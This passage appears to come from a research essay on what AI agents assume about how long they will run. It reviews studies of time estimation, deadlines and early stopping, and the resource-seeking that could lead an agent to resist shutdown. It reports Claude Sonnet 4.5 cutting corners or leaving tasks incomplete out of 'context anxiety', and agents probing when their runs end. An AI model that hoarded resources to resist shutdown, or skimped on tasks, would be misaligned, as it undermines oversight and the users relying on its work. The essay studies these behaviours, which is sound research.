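When a run can have one of two lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the longer run scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

This proposal removes less of the incentive to accumulate than the other two. An agent of this kind that knows it has 50 steps should still buy the machine at the first step and let its grain grow. But it has no reason to spend resources on extending a 10-step run to 50 steps, which is the part of resource-seeking that would make it resist shutdown.

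Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

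Thorstad is right that this measure leaves out a real loss, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap. How much it matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the agent must decide, it chooses at random and wastes much of what it could achieve. If a person controls the button, they can extend the run whenever the extra coins are worth having, so the agent's indifference matters much less.

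## What language-model agents appear to assume about how long they will run

Training rewards a model for consequences over some period, but when the model later works as an agent, it may have no information about how long the run will last. What it does with resources then depends on its assumptions about how much time has passed, how much remains in the task, and whether anything follows it.

An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A coding agent may know from timestamps that it has worked for an hour but not that its session will stop in five minutes, and it may expect a later session to pick up its files. In the grain store, the best share to spend depends on the steps remaining. Knowing the steps already taken helps only if the agent also knows the total, and expecting another task matters only if grain carries over. Some researchers announce the last round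 to the agent or give it the odds of another one. Otherwise, the agent has to guess how much time remains or keep track of a deadline it was given only once.

### Time already spent

A language model has no internal clock, so it must infer elapsed time from the text in its context. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well current agents do this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to automated research. The three agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the coding tool Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the coding tool Codex.

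For 23 of the tasks, the researchers asked each agent how long its finished run had taken. With the full record available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, the typical error grew to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's errors. On the other tasks, all three agents were typically off by a factor of 2 or less.

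The agents therefore seem to infer the time from cues such as file dates, build logs and the durations that test programs print. A simulated economy in plain text may contain none of these cues. Unless the environment prints the step number, an agent would have to count its own turns to tell step 10 from step 40.

An agent can also be shown the time and not use it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* using stored information, which can lose value as it ages, as grain does when *g* is below 1. An agent should recheck a share price it looked up an hour ago, but it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth twice. In the test conversations, a user returns after a short, medium or long gap and asks about something the agent has already looked up. People judged whether the agent should look it up again.

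On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models looked things up more often when given timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Cheng and colleagues found that further training on examples greatly improved several small ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents directly about time, and in their early trials many agents searched their own records for clock readings. In Cheng and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, the models had to infer that time mattered, and they rarely did. An agent that can report how long it has been working may still ignore that when it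 decides what to save.

### Time left in the task

In AgentTime's main experiment, agents were prompted to work on a task for the whole of a set period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next. The agents could check a clock, and nothing stopped them when the requested time was up.

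| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2× | 12.1× |

The typical deviation is the factor by which a run overshot or fell short of the requested time, so 1 is an exact match. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It adjusted its running time to the request much more when the work was open-ended. On one optimization problem, it worked for about an hour when asked for two and a half hours, and for less than four minutes when asked for ten minutes. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the results only modestly, so most of the difference between them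 comes from the models.

An agent can use all the time it is given even when it doesn't need it. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 ended with the agent putting itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished, and in 74 it went back over earlier work. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter.

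An agent that has finished its work and can't improve it gains nothing from more steps, however many remain. If such an agent stopped gathering resources, a researcher could not conclude that it thought the run was ending.

Sol and Astra were much better at keeping to a requested time than at predicting how long they would take when no time was set. Fable was about equally bad at both. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. Astra's were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it kept closely to requested times. Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3 on average.

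If a run ends when the task does, an agent that overestimates how long the task will take also overestimates how long it will run. Suppose an agent in the grain store, with logarithmic reward and no growth or discounting, always expects three times as many steps as actually remain. With *n* steps left, it spends 1/(3n) of its stock instead of 1/n. After a ten-step episode, about 34% of its grain is still in the store. This looks like hoarding, even though the agent planned correctly for the future it expected.

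Underestimating the number of steps left does more harm than overestimating it. An agent whose estimate is always a third of the true number spends 30% of its grain at the first of ten steps. It runs out at the eighth step and has nothing to spend at the last two.

### Keeping track of a deadline

An agent that is told its deadline at the start still has to notice it approaching. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds and no clock. Each message used up time at a simulated speaking speed of 150 words a minute.

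Pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only once, and in 32% when each turn also showed the seconds remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents accepted them far more often in the second.

The same model could negotiate quickly when the limit was set in turns. With a limit of between five and nine turns, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal. Under the time limit, negotiations lasted about seven turns on average, so most pairs had roughly enough turns to agree but behaved as if more were coming.

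One explanation is that the agents forgot the deadline. In follow-up experiments in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues repeated the original time limit at every turn without saying how much time remained. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| What the agents saw | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
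| Limit repeated each turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Remaining time shown each turn | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |

Repetition helped two of the models a little, so forgetting is at most part of the problem. Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. This instruction raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with a countdown in the same batch of runs. The instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did and slightly hurt GPT-5-mini.

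A vague warning at every turn that the deadline was approaching produced more deals than the exact countdown, so a lack of information about the time is not the whole explanation either. GPT-5.1-chat-latest may have a rough estimate of the time left and still not change its strategy until something in the prompt conveys urgency.

All these models are now old, and only five of the ten model configurations in the main comparison showed a statistically significant benefit from the countdown. Some could hardly close a deal under either condition, so their use of time can't be judged. Still, the results show that stating a deadline in the opening instructions does not guarantee that an agent will know which step is its last, as backward induction requires. If an agent fails to run down its stock, an experimenter should repeat the run with the remaining steps shown at every turn before concluding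 that the agent values the stock for its own sake.

### Mistaken endings

A model can also act as if its run is about to end when it isn't. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the AI company Cognition found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tracked how full its context window was, and as it neared the limit, it summarized its work and made quicker decisions to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

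Cognition fixed this by turning on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then assumed it had plenty of room and went back to working normally. This is close to an experiment on assumed horizons, because the change lengthened the model's assumed future without letting it use the extra room. It isn't a clean experiment, since turning on the larger window may have changed the model's behavior in other ways.

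Reaching the limit does not have to end the work. Many agents run in a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. A harness can summarize the earlier part of a conversation to free up space, which developers call compaction. Anthropic advised developers to tell the model about compaction and provided a sample prompt explaining that the model could continue indefinitely and should not stop early. Unlike Cognition's remedy, which changed how much space the model thought it had, this prompt changes what the model expects to happen when it runs out of space.

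Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from hurrying on long tasks. It had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with a written handover. The hurrying may therefore have been partly a habit triggered by long conversations, not only a calculation about the time left. Later Claude models appear to be much less prone to it.

While it was hurrying, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes and summaries for itself, according to Nolan's account of Cognition's findings. An agent that expected everything to stop at the limit would have little use for notes, unless it was writing them for the user. Hurrying and note-taking together fit an agent that expects its current context to end and the work to go on, but they also fit a model that learned in training to write a summary whenever space runs short.

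To save useful information for a later context, an agent must expect one and be good at choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on a test of difficult web searches regardless of its compaction budget, and that later versions of Claude became better at choosing what to remember. An agent that carries little of use into the next context may have tried to save information but chosen badly.

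### Stopping too soon

Agents sometimes stop early when no limit is near. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested five language models in three environments with hidden rules to discover, such as the laws of inheritance in an invented species. Each agent had a fixed number of steps in one version and decided when to submit its answer in the other.

When the task was to work out how a program transformed strings of letters, every model did much less if it could choose when to stop. DeepSeek-V3 went from about 93 tool calls to 22, and Qwen3-235B went from 99 to 25. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.4 points, but stopping early did not always lower scores. In the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored marginally better.

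Luo and colleagues suggest that some agents were overconfident or gave up. Either could happen without the agent believing that the run was about to end. An agent that wrongly thinks it has found the answer has no reason to run another experiment, even with a thousand steps left. The agents used 2025 models, and newer models may differ a good deal in their willingness to keep working.

An agent may also stop too early when a project spans several sessions and it starts each one without memory. In a later session, it may find the earlier progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists this among the common failures. Telling the agent that it has plenty of time would not correct the error, because it has misjudged how much work remains.

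### Patience in choices and advice

Even an agent that knows how long it will run may discount later rewards, so its patience has to be measured separately. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that offers smaller, sooner payments against larger, later ones. It summarizes the answers in a number *k*, with

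present value = amount/(1 + k × days of delay).

People in the comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, while the language models' values were below 0.005. A promise of $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today at 0.013 and about $67 at 0.005. The models therefore discounted delayed payments much less steeply than people did, but the payments were imaginary, so the models gave up nothing by waiting.

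The researchers also tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline by having them choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When only results within one to five years counted, the larger sum would arrive too late to be useful. The best commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the earlier payment at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that the researchers studied in depth, chose the later payment about half the time, mainly because its choice depended on the order in which the options were listed.

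In this small model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the preference for sooner or later outcomes to a group of components in the middle and upper layers. They then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the writing worse. Steering worked best several layers below the point where the preference was easiest to detect, so finding where a model represents time does not immediately show how to control it.

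When a prompt stated a time frame, the model's internal activity lay along a curve running from seconds to centuries. The most relevant result for unstated endings is that activity for prompts without a time frame began away from this curve but had moved onto it by the time the model was about to answer. The model may therefore have filled in the missing time frame. If the same happened in an agent, researchers might be able to read its assumed horizon directly from its internal activity. So far the finding covers one small model and one kind of financial question, and it concerns when an investment should pay off, not how long the model expects to run.

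Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking help with spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. On the median wealth path, these people spent down their savings in retirement more slowly than standard life-cycle theory recommends. In that theory's terms, GPT-5.2 advised people as if they had an unusually high discount factor, meaning that they were unusually patient.

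The model may have looked so patient because it followed rules of thumb that ignore the approaching end. Choukhmane and colleagues found that it often relied on simple rules, such as withdrawing a fixed amount or share in retirement. In the undiscounted grain store, the right share to spend rises from 4% with 25 steps left to 20% with five left. An adviser that recommends 4% throughout gives the same advice as a very patient agent, with γ at 0.96, in an endless episode.

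GPT-5.2 also advised sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, which is hard to explain by patience alone. When a more detailed prompt mentioned life-cycle planning, the model recommended smoother spending and relied less on simple rules. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar overall results. All of this advice was about the user's future, so it is at best weak evidence of how a model would manage its own resources.

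### What a purchase reveals

An experimenter can learn about an agent's assumed horizon without asking by offering it the machine at different prices. By the payback rule, an agent that does not discount should pay a price of *k* units only if it expects more than *k* further steps. With discounting, the most it should pay is

H = γ × P(1) + γ² × P(2) + γ³ × P(3) + …,

where P(j) is the probability, in the agent's own view, that the run lasts at least *j* more steps. If the agent buys at a price of 20 in one run and refuses at 30 in another, *H* lies between 20 and 30.

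*H* depends on both how much the agent discounts and how long it expects the episode to last. An *H* of 25 could come from an agent that does not discount and expects exactly 25 more steps, or from one with a γ of 0.98 that expects about 52 more, with the same chance of stopping after each. The experimenter can separate the two factors by first measuring γ in episodes of announced length, where the agent does not have to guess when the episode will end.

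Offering the machine at different points in the run shows what kind of ending the agent assumes. The table gives the highest price an agent should pay if it does not discount.

| What the agent assumes | Offered at step 1 | Offered at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends at step 50 | 49 | 30 |
| A 2% chance of stopping after each step | 49 | 49 |
| A constant chance of stopping, equally likely to be 1% or 10% | 54 | 86 |

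An agent that expects to stop on a fixed date spends less as that date approaches. An agent that doesn't know its chance of stopping spends more after surviving 19 steps, because its survival suggests that the chance is low.

A purchase isn't evidence of how long an agent expects to run if it would have bought the machine anyway. It may buy out of habit, because its instructions present investment as good, or because it assumes that equipment counts in the final score. To check for habit, the experimenter can offer a machine that produces nothing, or one that would take a million steps to pay for itself. The experimenter should also check that the agent follows the payback rule when it knows the episode's length. Qwen3-4B would probably fail that test, since it often chose a payment that would arrive too late.

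Spending rates are even easier to misread. In the simulated Nepalese town, agents still held 96.7% of their windfall after 311 hours. An undiscounted agent in the grain store without growth would hold that much if it were planning for about 9,400 hours, or roughly 13 months. Nothing suggests that the town's agents were planning that far ahead, and agents that held back for any other reason would produce the same estimate.

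### Whether anything follows the task

None of these studies measures how long an agent expects its deployment to last. AgentTime's forecasts stop at the end of the task, the financial questionnaire covers hypothetical payments, and the savings advice is about human lives.

Asking an agent how long it will run would be simple, but its answer would be hard to interpret. A session may last ten minutes, the project it belongs to may last a month, and the company may offer the model for a year. The agent could truthfully give any of these answers. Which one matters depends on what the agent cares about and what it can pass on to other sessions. For instance, a file may help the next session on the same project but do nothing for the thousands of other sessions running on the same model.

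An agent's preparations for later sessions do not establish how long it assumes it will run, because the harness may require them, as it did in Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation reporting that some agents have tried to find out when their runs would end, but this does not show what those agents had assumed beforehand.
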